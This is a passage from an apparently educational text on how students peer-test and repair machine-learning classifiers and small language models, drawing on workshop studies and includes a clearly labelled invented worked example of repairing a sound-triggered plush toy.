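Repeating an input lets testers distinguish a steady failure from an occasional one. An input that fails 40% of the time passes a single try 60% of the time and three in a row about 22% of the time. In the origami study, Dwivedi and colleagues often saw a classifier jump between classes while a child held up a single object, so one reading can easily be misleading. A row with five repeats may take two minutes, which leaves time for only two rows in a five-minute turn. Testers who mainly want variety could do two or three repeats instead.

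The suspected cause needs its own column, preferably with a question mark, because it is a guess. Kevin, the boy whose blue coat triggered one of his origami classes, later blamed the remaining problems on the light in the room and proposed that the app cancel out white light. According to Dwivedi and colleagues, the real cause was the background of his new pictures. If his worksheet had said only "light problem", it would have recorded a wrong explanation and left out what he observed. Keeping the guess separate from the observation limits the harm if the guess is wrong, and a correct guess can save the builder an hour.

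### What recordings add

Testers run more tests than they write down, especially when they are enjoying themselves. In *Rapid Testing, Duck Lips, and Tilted Cameras*, Vogelstein, Konda and colleagues studied how teenagers test filters in their own way. As the title suggests, the tests come quickly, and testers don't stop to fill in a seven-column log after each one. A recording preserves the tests they don't log, including the successful ones, which they seldom think worth noting.

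Recordings also preserve the exact input. The screen recordings in the origami study contained the webcam picture, the confidence scores, the number of training examples and the sound from the microphone. "Flower, held up to camera, wrong class" is a decent worksheet entry, but the recording of Alan testing Ben's classifier also shows where he held the flower each time and how the scores changed as he moved it. For a sound classifier, the audio track preserves the word as the tester said it and can be played back to check a repaired model. A loudspeaker changes the sound a little, so it is better to have the tester repeat the word live if they are still around.

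The tester's reasoning is the hardest thing to write down. People talk while they test, and a listener can often work out why they tried something and what they made of the result. In the origami study, fixed cameras also recorded the group discussions, so the researchers could see actions that a child didn't comment on.

Someone has to watch the recordings, and that takes a long time. Dwivedi and colleagues analysed 5.5 hours of video. To reconstruct the second week of the filter workshop, three researchers went through 25 hours of screen recordings and noted what the participants were doing every two minutes, making about 750 notes. For Ishmael and Ziyi's audit of a single filter, the researchers watched 15 hours of recordings twice. A teacher can't review recordings this closely and doesn't need to. If the note-taker writes the clock time next to each surprising row, the builder can watch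 only those thirty seconds.

In the origami study, the screen recordings of five of the 14 children weren't saved properly. The researchers filled the gaps where they could from the partner's screen recording, the fixed cameras, photographs and field notes. It helps to record for a minute and check that the file opens before anyone starts testing. The worksheet also has to be complete enough to use on its own if the recording is lost.

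### Consent when the testers are minors

In the workshops, researchers asked parents or guardians for consent and the young people for assent, meaning their own agreement to take part. For the origami study, the parents' signed consent explicitly covered audio and video recording. Forms have to go out well before the session, and some won't come back. Nineteen teenagers attended the plush-toy workshop, but only 11 had both a guardian's consent and their own assent to the research. In the audit workshop, 13 of 15 had both.

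One person's missing consent can affect other people's data. In the first week of the filter workshop, the researchers recorded only three of the four groups because one student had not consented to the study. The problem is worse in a peer audit because testers rotate. If there is a camera at every project, a tester who has not consented will appear in nearly all of the recordings within half an hour. The organiser can let the consenting testers rotate among themselves, record only the screens of models that don't use a camera or microphone, or skip recording and rely on the worksheets.

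If a child trains a classifier with her face in view, the saved project can contain dozens of pictures of her. The game *Breakable Machine* keeps all its data in the classroom and deletes it automatically when the session ends. This protects the pupils, but a teacher who wants a record of what fooled the classifier has to write it down before closing the game. For the filter workshop, the researchers supplied phones, computers and private TikTok accounts so that nobody had to use their own, and an adult was present whenever the teenagers used them.

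These precautions come from university studies that an ethics board approved. An ordinary lesson falls under the school's rules instead, and it may not need recordings if its only purpose is to improve the models.

### Discussing the results

The simplest way to finish a session is with a discussion. In the origami study, an adult wrote the main ideas from the children's presentations on a whiteboard. The researchers asked what tricks the children had used to stop the mistakes and whether the classifier worked all the time, and these questions would suit most sessions. Discussion is useful because the tester knows what happened and the builder knows what is in the training data. When Tester B reports the trouble with the fan, the builder can say whether a fan was ever running while she recorded.

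A written report takes longer, but it remains available after the session. It should be written for a specific reader. In the first week of the filter workshop, the reports were meant to help the teenagers who had designed the filters improve them. Ishmael and Ziyi presented theirs as a humorous TikTok video. Morales-Navarro and colleagues thought such short videos were fun to make, but suggested infographics, data visualisations or longer videos for the future. A builder who has to repair something will also want the worksheet.

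Testers should be able to correct what they have written. On Maarek and McGregor's website, one student submitted a comment by accident and couldn't change it. Maarek and McGregor proposed allowing changes while keeping the earlier versions. They also added a discussion board where the tester and the programmer can answer each other. On paper, testers can cross out a line but leave it legible, which also keeps the earlier version.

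### Common breakdowns and their signs

Some sessions fail because a partner does nothing. Maarek and McGregor tried peer testing with 11 students in Edinburgh and Dubai, who wrote solutions to two small Python exercises and tested each other's work in pairs, once through the website and once by email. Some students couldn't take part properly because their partner never engaged. Maarek and McGregor recommend using groups instead of pairs, and giving some marks for taking part and for writing a reflective report afterwards. Idleness is easier to spot in a classroom than when partners are on different continents, but it can still go unnoticed when everyone looks busy. Long gaps between the times on a worksheet are a sign of it, as is a model that has no rows from one of its testers.

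In the same trial, students found the many failing tests discouraging, but most of the failures came from mistakes in the tests rather than from the website. Similar problems can occur in a classifier session, such as when a microphone is muted or a tester has misread the factsheet. On the website, students can first try their tests on a correct solution supplied by the teacher. For a classifier, the nearest equivalent is an input that is known to work. If the builder says "off" at the start of each turn and the lamp stays on, something is wrong with the setup, and the next tester's results won't mean much until somebody fixes it.

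Vague notes such as "Doesn't work very well" or "gets confused by noise" are hard to fix later. They leave out the input and the expected class, so the builder cannot repeat the test or count it. One way to catch them early is to stop after the first five minutes and have each pair give one row to another pair, who try to carry out the test from the description alone. If the second pair has to ask a question, the first pair adds the answer to the row.

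Sometimes a result can't be reproduced even though its description is clear. Someone may have retrained the model, changed a setting or opened the curtains, or the failure may only happen occasionally. The top line of the worksheet rules out retraining, and the conditions column helps check for changes in settings or lighting. If the test was repeated several times and gave mixed answers from the beginning, the discrepancy needs no further explanation. A result that nobody can reproduce should stay in the log, marked as such, because deleting it would make the model look better than it was on the day.

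Builders who coach are harder to catch because they mean well. The signs are a tester whose results improve steadily during her turn, first attempts missing from the sheet, and remarks such as "a bit closer" on the recording. Adults also coach. In the origami study, an adult suggested that Sandy's classifier was responding to glasses and a scarf. This was good teaching, but the worksheet should credit the adult so that readers don't overestimate what children find without help. In an audit, the builder can sit at another table while others test her model. In builder-led testing she has to be there, so the organiser can ask her to keep quiet until the tester has made her first attempt and the note-taker has written it down.

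## What peers found in the published workshops

Morales-Navarro and colleagues published the fullest count of what peers find, from the workshop in which Armando and Jamal made their plush toy. They identified 50 failure cases by searching the worksheets and recordings from the four testing sessions. Researchers at later workshops mostly studied what young people learned and didn't count failures.

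### Fifty failure cases

Fifty cases among 11 teenagers is between four and five each on average. The paper doesn't report how many tests went as expected, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. The researchers counted instances, so there may be fewer than 50 separate faults. For example, three testers had the same trouble with the toy's "row" class, which may account for three of the 50.

The researchers grouped the 50 cases by the cause that the teenage testers suspected. The testers blamed a lack of variety in the training data in 26% of the cases (13), too few examples in 26% (13), the circumstances of recording in 22% (11) and the design of the classes in 6% (3). The paper doesn't account for the other ten cases, for which the testers may have suggested no cause. If the researchers filed some cases under two causes, more than ten are unaccounted for.

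The complaints about variety concerned voices and bodies. Rafik advised Dwayne, who had built a sound classifier, to add different accents and ways of saying each word. Tavon's classifier recognised moves from the anime series *Naruto*, and after watching his classmates try it, he decided he needed examples from people with different body types. Keesha, who was making the dance game, also mentioned height and baggy clothes.

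Jamal found that Naeem's sound classifier "works sometimes but other times doesn't". He noticed that it had only ten samples per class and told Naeem to record more. This advice overlaps with the advice about variety. Ten more recordings of Naeem's own voice might not make the classifier work much better for a stranger, while ten recordings of ten different people would add variety as well as number. If the model then improved, nobody could tell whether it had needed more examples or more varied ones.

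Trisha noticed that a face mask could confuse Dwayne's image classifier, because he had worn a mask in some of the training pictures for one class. The classifier could then associate the mask with that class, as Kevin's did with his blue coat. Her diagnosis is impressive because none of the teenagers had taken a machine learning course before the workshop. It is also easy to check by putting a mask on and taking it off.

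In one of the three cases about class design, Dwayne's "hello" class contained recordings of people saying "hi", "hello" and "greetings", but the model classified only "hi" correctly. Rafik called Dwayne's classes "too broad" and recommended a separate class for each word. Tavon had the opposite problem, because two of his classes used poses so similar that one of them needed a new pose.

Rafik may have been right about "hello", but a class can hold three words if the training data contains enough examples of each. Dwayne remarked that the class was small, and his background class had about three times as much data as any other. A shortage of "hello" and "greetings" recordings could therefore explain the failure just as well. In that case, splitting the class without adding recordings would leave three even smaller classes. Dwayne could have checked by recording more examples of the two failing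 words and retesting the single class.

The paper reports no such checks for any of the cases. The figures 13, 13, 11 and 3 therefore count what teenagers suspected, which may differ a good deal from what was wrong with the models. They also depend on what testers can notice. Morales-Navarro and colleagues suggest that class design came up so rarely either because these projects had few such faults or because the faults are harder to recognise. The second explanation seems plausible, because a tester can see that she is taller than the builder but has to ask what is in a class to find out that it mixes three words.

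The builders took the criticism seriously, and Armando planned to record more background noise. But the researchers didn't measure any model before and after its repair, so the study can't show whether following a peer's advice improved the models.

### Interviews with deliberately faulty classifiers

For the peer-audit workshop, Morales-Navarro and colleagues used a different kind of evidence, interviews with the 13 teenagers a week before the workshop and again on its last day. They interviewed the teenagers in pairs, for 23 minutes on average. In each interview, the teenagers tried out two image classifiers that the researchers had deliberately made faulty. After a few minutes, the researchers showed them the training data and asked why the classifiers got certain pictures wrong and how to fix the problem.

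Four classifiers had gaps in their training pictures. One, which sorted berries, was trained on strawberries of every shape, size and colour but only a few, very similar blueberries and blackberries, and it took a blackberry for a strawberry. A pet classifier was trained only on white rabbits and took a brown one for a cat. In the training pictures for a classifier of drawing tools, every pencil appeared with a hand and no other tool did, so it tended to mistake a marker in someone's hand for a pencil. Lou noticed that a sea animal classifier called every close-up a shark, and Iván noticed that all its training pictures of dolphins showed them out of the water.

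On average, each teenager suspected 6.9 possible faults in the data or the model's design before the workshop and 12.8 after it. Only one teenager mentioned the context of the training pictures in the first interview, and ten did in the second. In the classifier task, every kind of suspected fault became more common except a shortage of data. The teenagers seem to have learned to look beyond adding more examples, which had been very popular advice in the plush-toy workshop.

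The number of times they suspected a classifier of bias fell from 131 to 92. "Bias" had a broad meaning here. Kayla, for instance, said the pet classifier was biased against German Shepherds because it labeled them as cats but classified Dalmatians and corgis correctly. Suspicions about context or location rose from 11 to 36, but if the researchers counted each instance under only one heading, the total for all other suspicions of bias fell from 120 to 56.

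A shorter list of suspected biases may be a sign of progress. Someone who works out that a hand in the picture makes the classifier answer "pencil" no longer needs to list the marker, the crayon and the paintbrush as separate biases. Morales-Navarro and colleagues point out that in the second interview the teenagers connected the biases they saw with faults in the data and the model's design.

A less flattering explanation for the rise in remarks about context is that the teenagers may have seen different classifiers in each interview. All the examples that the paper assigns to an interview place the pet classifier in the first and the drawing tools and sea animals in the second. That would make the rise much less surprising, since hands and leaping dolphins are matters of context, while white rabbits are a matter of colour. The interviews also included a task with DALL-E mini, a program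 that generates pictures from written descriptions, and this task varied less between the two interviews. The number of teenagers who noticed biases in its pictures rose modestly, from nine to 12, as did the number who suspected faults in its data or design, from eight to ten.

The study had no control group. Between the interviews, the teenagers received lessons, built classifiers and audited each other's work. Any of these could have helped them notice more in the second interview, as could practice from the first. Morales-Navarro and colleagues propose a future study with three groups: one would design models, one would audit them, and one would do both. The teenagers were also interviewed in pairs, which makes the averages harder to interpret because one teenager's remark can easily prompt the other's.

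The researchers also did not evaluate whether the suspected faults and proposed repairs were sound. They could have done so quite easily with these classifiers, since they had planted many of the faults themselves. Suppose one teenager names six possible faults and another names 12, and both lists include the planted one. The longer list is no better as a diagnosis, and it gives the builder twice as much to check. A score for finding the planted fault would be a better measure of the teenagers' usefulness to a builder than the rise from 6.9 to 12.8.

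### What the auditors reported about real projects

Auditors in the same workshop reached more practical conclusions about their classmates' projects. One was that Andrés's basketball glove failed for players six feet or taller. Another was that Iván and Walter's fighting game worked well only in front of plain white walls with one person in the frame.

These findings show when the project fails, so a builder can act on them or at least put a warning on her factsheet. The finding about height has a plausible physical explanation. When two arms swing at the same rate, the acceleration at the hand is proportional to the length of the arm, so an arm 15% longer produces about 15% more acceleration. If Andrés trained the classifier on shorter players, a tall player's readings might fall outside the range of its training data.

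The finding may rest on very few people, though, because few teenagers of 14 or 15 are six feet tall. A player that tall may also have been an adult who moved differently. In their later work on auditing in five steps, Morales-Navarro and colleagues wrote that earlier similar activities, including their own, had mostly centred on one or two observations. The peer-audit paper presents these findings as illustrations and doesn't analyse the audit reports, so it contains no count to compare with the 50 failure cases.

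### Seven small language models

In July 2025, researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and a science centre ran a two-week workshop in which 16 teenagers aged 14 and 15 built language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). *Building to Understand* (Morales-Navarro, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes the first week. The teenagers made seven models, including ones that generated recipes, song lyrics and film scripts. They collected the training texts and chose the settings, and the researchers trained the models overnight with nanoGPT, a compact reimplementation of OpenAI's GPT-2.

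One of the settings was the temperature, which controls how random the text is. A language model gives every possible next token a raw output, divides each output by the temperature, and turns the results into probabilities with the same formula as a classifier. The program then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. Two tokens with raw outputs of 2 and 0 get probabilities of 88% and 12% at a temperature of 1. At 0.4, the lowest setting in the workshop, the split is 99% to 1%, and at 1.6, the highest, it is 78% to 22%.

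This makes peer testing harder in two ways. The same prompt can produce a passable recipe once and nonsense the next time, so a single trial is even less informative than it is with a classifier. Testers also can't write down an expected class, because a request for a pancake recipe has no single correct answer, so they have to judge whether the text is good enough.

On the fourth day, the teenagers examined the output of their own models and then evaluated each other's. They answered three open questions: what they noticed in other people's models, which models worked better, and why. They then revised their training data, and the researchers trained new versions overnight.

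| Model | Change to the training data | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes from TV shows | Laid out the recipes more clearly | 22,790 | 22,794 |
| General recipes | Added spaces, deleted gibberish | 186,516 | 186,257 |
| *Transformers* scripts | Replaced explicit words | 217,879 | 217,835 |
| Graduation speeches | Removed personal details | 43,745 | 41,000 |
| Horror scripts based on *Bluey*, a children's cartoon | Removed links, explicit language and one film; added 20 episodes | 226,484 | 180,826 |
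| Song lyrics | Changed the sources | 93,616 | 21,371 |
| Animal facts | Removed references and symbols | 85,643 | 53,707 |

Six of the seven datasets got smaller. These teenagers mostly cleaned up the data they had, whereas the builders of classifiers had repeatedly heard that they needed more examples. Cleaning makes sense for a model that imitates its training text, because web links and stray symbols in the data can appear in its output.

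It is unclear how many of these changes came from peers. On the same day, the teenagers had studied their own models' output and discussed cards with questions about harm and discrimination, which could just as well have led them to remove explicit words. The effect of the changes is also unclear. The first versions of the TV recipe model trained for at most 1,600 rounds and the new ones for 2,400, so any improvement could have come from the longer training. The retrained model still made mistakes. One of its recipes repeats "teaspoon salt" several times and includes the instruction "mix well with lavender on a little positioned".

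Morales-Navarro and colleagues analysed the teenagers' understanding rather than the models' failures. They identified ten technical ideas, such as that the quality of the data shapes the output, and ten social and ethical ones, but deliberately didn't count how often each came up. The workshop did include a systematic audit, but of ChatGPT rather than the teenagers' own models. Morales-Navarro had planned both the model building and the ChatGPT audit from the start, as described in *Investigating Youth’s Technical and Ethical Understanding of Generative Language Models* (2025). *Demystifying AI/ML* (Esalomi, Servat and colleagues, 2025) reports that over the two weeks the teenagers' explanations of AI moved from simple inputs and outputs to the processes in between, and that they came to connect bias with society and human decisions. Neither result shows how well they could find faults in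 a classmate's model.

An earlier school workshop suggests that builders may need less help from peers when their model generates text. Morales-Navarro, Noh and Kafai (2025), in *Building babyGPTs*, followed three of its 35 pupils, who trained a model on scripts of Marvel films. The pupils also looked at other groups' models, but they found many faults in their own. They laughed at invented words, complained that the script didn't show who was speaking, and concluded that the story had "no direction". A builder can see for herself that a script is garbled, but she may not discover that a speech classifier fails for other people until they try it. Peers may still help with text generators by trying prompts that the builder wouldn't think of or by objecting to something that doesn't bother her.

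Other recent studies are close to peer testing but not quite examples of it. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (Solyst and Peng, 2025), 17 teenagers looked for problems in image generators, image search and search suggestions. They drew on their hobbies, social identities and knowledge of fast-moving trends, which peers could also use to test a classmate's model. However, the systems they examined were made by professionals. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), young children turned familiar toys into talking characters and repeatedly tested and revised them during a shared storytelling activity. The children described a personality for each toy instead of collecting training data, so the usual advice to record more examples would not have helped them.

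### The missing comparison between builders and peers

None of these studies shows how many failures peers find that the builder would have missed. The builders may have already known about some of the 50 cases in the plush-toy workshop. Armando, for instance, knew that he had recorded his samples in the gardens and might have noticed on his own how a noisy room affected his model. Morales-Navarro and colleagues suggest future research on the difference between testing one's own model and testing a peer's.

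The language-model workshop hints at what such research might find. Drummer Boy, who was building the general recipe generator, asked one of the makers of the lyrics model, "What if you get sued for the other people's lyrics?" A few minutes later, he said "anyone can use it" about the recipes his own group had taken from the internet. According to Morales-Navarro and colleagues, the teenagers could quite easily see the possible limitations of a peer's project but were often more optimistic about their own. Some of them apparently went easy on their own creations, which software testers' habit of trying what ought to work had given little reason to expect. However, this evidence concerns copyright and the social effects of AI, and may not carry over to whether a builder notices that "row" keeps failing.

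A fairly small experiment could test this directly. Forty builders each test their own classifier for 15 minutes and log every failure. The organiser then randomly divides them into two groups. In one group, the builders keep testing for another 15 minutes, and in the other, a classmate takes over. Nobody retrains a model between the two periods. Someone who doesn't know who wrote which log then counts the failures that appeared only in the second period. If builders find one new failure on average and classmates find four, changing the tester accounts for about three additional failures per model. Without the group that continues alone, the organiser would attribute all four to the change of tester, even though extra time alone accounts for one.

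The same builders could then repair their models, and someone who had not taken part in the testing could try the old and new versions on a fresh set of inputs. This would show whether the peers' reports led to better models. Tools for keeping such a record already exist. In a 2023 study by Tiffany Tseng and colleagues, which Morales-Navarro and colleagues describe, children aged 11 to 14 and their parents collected both training and test examples and could see how a model's performance changed over time.

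## From a reported failure to its cause and repair

To repair a reported failure, the builder first reproduces it on the unchanged model. She then varies one condition at a time to see what the failure depends on, and writes down at least two explanations that fit. Next she makes one change to the training data that should give different results depending on which explanation is right, and retrains the model. Finally she reruns the inputs that failed, along with some that used to work.

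### The singing plush toy

Two of the complaints about Armando and Jamal's toy concerned noise. According to Morales-Navarro and colleagues, Rafik blamed the false alarms on the background class, which had only four samples while each of the other classes had more than 20. Naeem noticed that the toy worked only when the room was quiet and advised the pair to record in louder places than the gardens they had used.

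These may be two separate failures. In Rafik's case, a tune starts when nobody has said a key word. Naeem's complaint may also cover key words that the toy missed. More background recordings could stop the false alarms, but the toy could still miss "row" in a noisy room because the training data would contain no "row" with chatter behind it.

The workshop went no further than these explanations, so the rest of the toy's story here is invented. Armando and Jamal start with the false alarms. Nobody can repeat "random noise", so they leave the toy running in the classroom for five minutes, ask everyone to avoid the key words, and count six tunes. They then change one condition at a time, keeping the microphone where it is. The toy stays silent when the room is empty. It starts again when people scrape their chairs, and stops when they stop. Going back to the earlier condition is worth the extra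 minute, because something else might have changed at the same moment as the chairs. (In the origami study, Sandy's adult partner did this by putting her scarf back on.)

The number of samples could matter in two ways. Four clips can't contain many kinds of noise, and a classifier tends to favour classes that were common in its training data. If a sound resembles "row" and background equally, a model trained on the same number of samples for each would give both 50%. With 20 "row" samples and four background samples, the odds shift towards "row" by a factor of five, and the scores become 83% for "row" and 17% for background. The scores from a small network trained for a few seconds will match these only roughly.

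The other explanation is that the background clips were recorded in the wrong surroundings. If all four contain birds and wind, a scraping chair may resemble them no more than it resembles "row", and adding more clips of birds and wind would not change that.

Both explanations fit the symptom, and either would be a reason to record more background noise. If Armando did that in the classroom, the toy would probably improve, but he wouldn't know why. To find out, the pair make two copies of the project. They add 16 background clips from the gardens to one copy, and 16 clips from a corridor, a café, a bus and a kitchen to the other. Both copies now have 20 background clips, so they differ only in where the new ones came from.

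They also record 40 clips of classroom noise and 30 clips of key words for testing, and use none of these in training. They play the same clips to all three versions, through the same loudspeaker at the same volume. Any distortion from the loudspeaker then affects every version equally. The invented results are:

| Version | Background clips | Noise taken for a key word | Key words recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
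| Original | 4 from the gardens | 31 of 40 | 27 of 30 |
| More from the old place | 20 from the gardens | 24 of 40 | 27 of 30 |
| More from new places | 4 from the gardens, 16 from elsewhere | 9 of 40 | 25 of 30 |

Adding sixteen clips from the gardens removed seven false alarms, while adding sixteen from new places removed 22. The number of clips seems to matter somewhat, and where they were recorded much more. If both copies had dropped to nine false alarms, too few clips would have been enough to explain the fault. If neither had improved, the pair would have had to look for another cause, perhaps in the key-word recordings. The better repair may have a drawback, since the toy now misses two more real words, as the last column shows.

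Using the same clips also makes it easier to judge whether the difference is due to luck. Suppose 16 clips fooled only the garden version, one fooled only the new-places version, and eight fooled both. If the place made no difference, each of the 17 clips that fooled only one version would have been equally likely to fool either. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 1 would then happen about once in 3,600 times. This calculation assumes the clips are independent, which 40 recordings of one classroom probably aren't. Retraining also varies by chance because the weights start from random values, so it would be sensible to train each version three times.

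A real experiment supports this. In *Normalise or condition?*, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognise ten spoken commands next to a drone's rotors. After training on clean speech, it got 98% of clean test clips right but mistook every clip of pure rotor noise for a word. It mistook 43% of the noise clips for words when the training data included general background noise, and 3.6% when it included noise from a different drone. But the networks that handled rotor noise well still responded dozens of times an hour to sounds such as footsteps and traffic. Adding other sounds and other words to the training data roughly halved these false alarms. This suggests recording many kinds of noise for the toy's training data, and expecting false alarms from any kind that is missing.

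Naeem's complaint would need a separate experiment with the key-word recordings. The pair could add ten clips of "row" from the gardens to one copy and ten from noisy rooms to another, then test both on words spoken over chatter.

Aashvi's advice to add different voices raises the same question of number versus variety. Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, kept the total recording time constant and varied the number of speakers. With 150 minutes of Mandarin, the character error rate on unfamiliar accents fell from 60.3% with five speakers to 39.9% with 15. With 300 minutes of English, the error rate fell only from 17.3% to 15.7%. When they trained on a single English speaker, more hours helped with familiar accents but not with unfamiliar ones. Choosing speakers with different accents made little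 difference once the number of speakers was fixed. These systems transcribe whole sentences, so the numbers won't carry over to a toy with three key words. Still, ten classmates saying "row" twice each would probably provide better training data than Armando saying it 20 times.

### Symptoms and tests

Other faults from the workshop also have at least two plausible explanations. Each test below changes something on which the explanations disagree.

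| Symptom | Likely cause | Rival explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word works for the builder but not for others | Data diversity: too few voices | Too few recordings | Add ten clips of the builder to one copy and one clip each of ten new people to another; test both on somebody who is in neither |
| The same input works only sometimes | Sample number: too few in every class | Distance, angle or noise changes between tries | Fix the conditions and repeat; then retrain on half the samples and see whether failures rise |
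| One class hardly ever wins | Sample number: far fewer than in other classes | Its samples all come from one setting | Trim the other classes to the same size and retrain |
| The model fails when a new person uses it in a new room | Context: all training data come from one room | The person differs from the builder | Have the builder test in the new room and the new person in the old one |
| The model confuses two poses in both directions | Class design: the poses are too similar | Too few samples | Replace one pose with a very different one, using the same number of samples |
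| Only one of the words in a class works | Class design: the class is too broad | Too few recordings of the other words | Add recordings of the failing words without splitting the class |

Retraining on half the samples is the easiest of these tests because it needs no new recordings. If the model does far worse with five samples per class than with ten, another ten of the same kind will probably help, but if it does about as well, they probably won't help much. Naeem's sound classifier, which had ten samples per class, would have been a good candidate for this test.

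### How John and Kevin repaired their classifiers

A repair can remove the reported failure without making the model do what its builder wanted. John, aged eight, correctly suspected that his origami classifier faltered for an adult because his own face was in the training pictures. To remove the face, he covered the camera completely with a sticker, which also removed the background. "It was easier because, with the face, you have to do it exactly," he explained. Dwivedi and colleagues point out that this turned his classifier into a colour identifier.

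If John had only asked the adult to try again, his repair would have looked perfect, because with the camera covered it makes no difference who is sitting in front of it. Testing two different shapes folded from paper of the same colour would have exposed the problem. John could also have kept the model and changed its factsheet to say, accurately, that it recognises colours.

Kevin, who was 13, had a classifier that still mixed up its classes after he added more pictures. He deleted the faulty samples and started again eight times, but he wore his blue coat in the new pictures too, so the classifier kept relying on it. Deleting every sample doesn't remove a fault caused by something the builder does in every recording. Starting over was usual in this study, where every child reset a class at least once and only four ever added pictures to an existing one.

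When somebody pointed out the coat, Kevin bent down out of the frame and recorded again. The new pictures left out the coat but showed more of the background, while the pictures for the other classes stayed the same. The classifier could now use the background to separate the classes. Kevin saw that it was still confused and blamed the white light in the room.

Two quick tests could have helped him. He could have dimmed the light without moving anything, then restored the light and held a plain sheet of paper behind the origami. If only the sheet changed the answers, the light was probably not the cause. A better repair would have been to record every class again in the same clothes and place, and from the same distance. A coat or a wall that appears equally in every class can't help to tell the classes apart.

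### Checking patterns in crowdsourced reports

Professional developers have the same problem with many more reports. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) studied a model that detects, with over 99% accuracy, whether people in portraits are wearing glasses. They showed paid online workers pictures the model had got wrong, asked why they thought it had failed, and collected 163 short answers. Ten people with at least three years' experience in machine learning then looked for patterns in the answers using Deblinder, a program that places similar phrases close together. Seven suspected that the model failed on glasses with thin, clear or missing rims, five suspected dark or tinted lenses, and four suspected covered eyes.

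Cabrera and colleagues give two reasons for not stopping there. The reports describe only failures, so a pattern in them may simply reflect what people tested. Suppose testers report 15 failures of the plush toy, 12 of them with high voices, but high voices also made up 48 of the 60 tests. The toy then failed in a quarter of the tests for both high voices (12 of 48) and low voices (three of 12), which gives no sign that high voices cause more failures. The worksheet therefore needs the rows where nothing went wrong.

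The other reason is that people's explanations are guesses. Perhaps everyone with clear glasses in the failed pictures also wore them low on the nose, and that caused the errors. Deblinder therefore supports two checks. The developer can run the model on new pictures that fit the suspected pattern and count the errors. The developer can also alter one feature of a failed picture, for example by darkening the frames, and see whether the answer changes. For the toy, Armando could do the first check by finding new people with high voices. For the second, he could lower the pitch of a failed recording in an audio editor, though the editing may leave traces that also affect the answer.

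The researchers also tested whether the patterns helped with repair. They retrained the model with 673 extra pictures, chosen mostly to match the suspected weaknesses, and compared it with a model that got 644 ordinary extra pictures of people with and without glasses. The targeted pictures gave better results at almost every training-set size, although the advantage shrank as the set grew. This is decent evidence for collecting data where a model fails, but it doesn't show that the model got better at clear glasses in particular, because the researchers measured performance on the general test set.

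A later study found that many such explanations are wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, asked 15 computer science students to look at sets of 20 pictures, including many that an object detector had got wrong, and describe the kind of picture it did badly on. The researchers could check 136 of the descriptions on new pictures. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on matching pictures than on pictures of the same object in general. By this measure, 70 of the 136 descriptions (51%) were correct. When the students had seen a random sample of errors, the closest equivalent to a worksheet full of failures, 35% of their descriptions were correct.

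The students also couldn't have identified the correct explanations by counting the examples that fit. In the sets of pictures that algorithms had grouped together, the number matching a description didn't predict whether it was correct. Johnson and colleagues suggest looking for examples that contradict the explanation. Someone who thinks the toy fails on high voices, for instance, should look for a high voice that it gets right.

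More recent work has moved on to generative AI. *WeAudit* (2025) presents a system that helps ordinary users audit generative models and report problems to practitioners. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), Park, Barreto and colleagues interviewed four practitioners about what they need from audit records. Among other things, the practitioners wanted to know whether a failure still occurs after an attempted fix.

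### Retesting after a repair

Checking a repair by retrying the reported inputs makes most repairs look better than they are. One reason is that testers report inputs because they failed, and some of those failures were partly due to chance. Suppose ten inputs each fail 40% of the time, and testers saw each one fail once. On a second try, about six of the ten will pass even if the retraining achieved nothing. The builder can guard against this by keeping the old version and running both versions several times on each input.

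The builder may also have put the failed inputs into the training data. If Armando records Aashvi saying "row" and retrains, the toy will probably recognise Aashvi, but he still won't know whether it recognises anyone else. Three testers had trouble with this word, so he could retrain with recordings of two of them and test with the third, whose voice the model has not trained on. Holding back a few clips from each tester would be a weaker test, because the model would have trained on all three voices.

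A fuller check compares the repair with retraining on ordinary examples, as Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) did in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*. They started with 30 kinds of picture that people had identified as difficult for a strong image classifier, such as lemons next to tea, which it often labelled as consommé. They retrained it on 20 pictures of each kind and tested it on 50 others. Accuracy rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. When they instead retrained the original classifier on the same number of ordinary pictures of the same objects, accuracy rose to 82.5%. Without this comparison, they would have credited the whole 18.6-point gain to the choice of difficult pictures, although ordinary pictures could have supplied about half of it.

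They then looked for side effects. A classifier can get better at lemons by answering "consommé" less often, so they also tested it on pictures of consommé and other contrasting subjects. Accuracy on these was 91.3% before and 91.9% after, and accuracy on the general test set also stayed about the same. Armando should do a similar check after adding background clips, to make sure the toy hasn't started treating soft voices, such as a quiet "row", as noise.

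Such side effects can be common, especially when the repair adds classes. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) study inputs that an old model got right and its replacement gets wrong. In one ImageNet test, they retrained a model with additional classes and no special precautions, and 9.15% of the test pictures from the old classes went from right to wrong. The error rate on those classes rose only from 25.6% to 28.4%, because about 6% of the pictures went from wrong to right. A builder who looked only at the overall error rate would miss most of the changes.

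Rafik's advice to split Dwayne's "hello" class into three is a repair of this kind, so "hi", the one word that worked, needs retesting afterwards. In the ImageNet test, the new model misclassified about one in eight of the images the old model had classified correctly. If inputs fail independently at that rate, rerunning 10 that used to work would expose at least one new failure about 74% of the time, and rerunning 20 would expose one about 93% of the time.

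Retesting should also include ordinary inputs that nobody chose for their difficulty. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people to write questions either in the usual way or to make a model fail. Models trained on the questions meant to cause failures usually did better on other questions of that sort, but worse on a varied collection of other tests. A class that repairs its models using only the results of attempts to break them could have the same problem.

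Inputs held back for retesting gradually lose their value as the builder uses them to guide repairs. If Armando tests the toy on the third tester's voice after every repair and keeps adjusting it until the toy passes, he has fitted the toy to that voice, even though he never trained it on that voice. He should test most repairs on other recordings, save the held-back voice for the version he means to keep, and find a new volunteer if that version fails.

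## Estimating how many failures a session missed

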